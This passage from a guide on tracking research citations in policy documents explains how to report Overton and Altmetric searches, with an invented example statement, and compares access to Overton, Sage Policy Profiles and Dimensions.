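A citation count is hard to interpret, and impossible to repeat, without some details of the search. One is the search date, because Overton updates its index daily. Anyone using a bulk copy of the data should give the date of that copy instead of the search date. The maternity study gives separate dates for its Overton and Altmetric searches, which were about eleven weeks apart.

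Readers also need to know which databases and sources the search covered, which identifiers it used, and what share of the works Crossref contains. Overton lets users filter by type of source, so separate counts for governments, think tanks and intergovernmental bodies take little extra effort. A short statement can hold all of this, as in this invented example:

We searched Overton (all sources) and Altmetric (policy documents) on 3 November 2026 for 40 works, using DOIs, arXiv numbers, exact titles and authors' names. Crossref has records for 22 of the works. We opened every result we could and merged duplicates. Of the 34 citing documents we found, 9 came from governments, 5 from intergovernmental bodies and 20 from think tanks, including 8 of our own. DOI searches found 21 of the 34, and full-text searches found the other 13. We could not open 3 further documents.

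This is much more useful than "our work has been cited in 37 policy documents" because a reader can see that only nine governments' documents are involved, the institute cited itself eight times, and a DOI search alone would have missed more than a third of the total.

### What access costs

Overton is mainly a subscription service. In *Exploring the Policy Impact of African Research*, a 2024 talk, Adie said that a university or funder usually pays, but that access is free for people writing a research paper or poster. Overton also offers a 30-day free trial, which could be long enough for a small institute if it finishes its list of works first.

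Sage Policy Profiles is the free alternative. Social Science Space's *Sage Policy Profiles* says that researchers can export their results in one file, and Boston University's *SAGE Launches Policy Profiles Platform* says that the tool shows some second-order citations. But RSSC Blog's *Sage Policy Profiles* (2026) notes that users can't look up other academics. A foundation with 30 grantees would have to ask each of them to create a profile and share it.

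Users should also check whether a number on a profile refers to citations or policy documents. Sage's example shows 22 citations across 12 policy documents, so a researcher who reported "22 policy documents" would nearly double the true figure.

Someone without a subscription can see a paper's policy citations in the free version of Dimensions. They can also use a search engine to look for the paper's exact title on one government's website, which can find citations to arXiv papers that neither database has matched. This is slow, and search engines don't index every PDF, but checking ten papers against a handful of important institutions would take a day or two.
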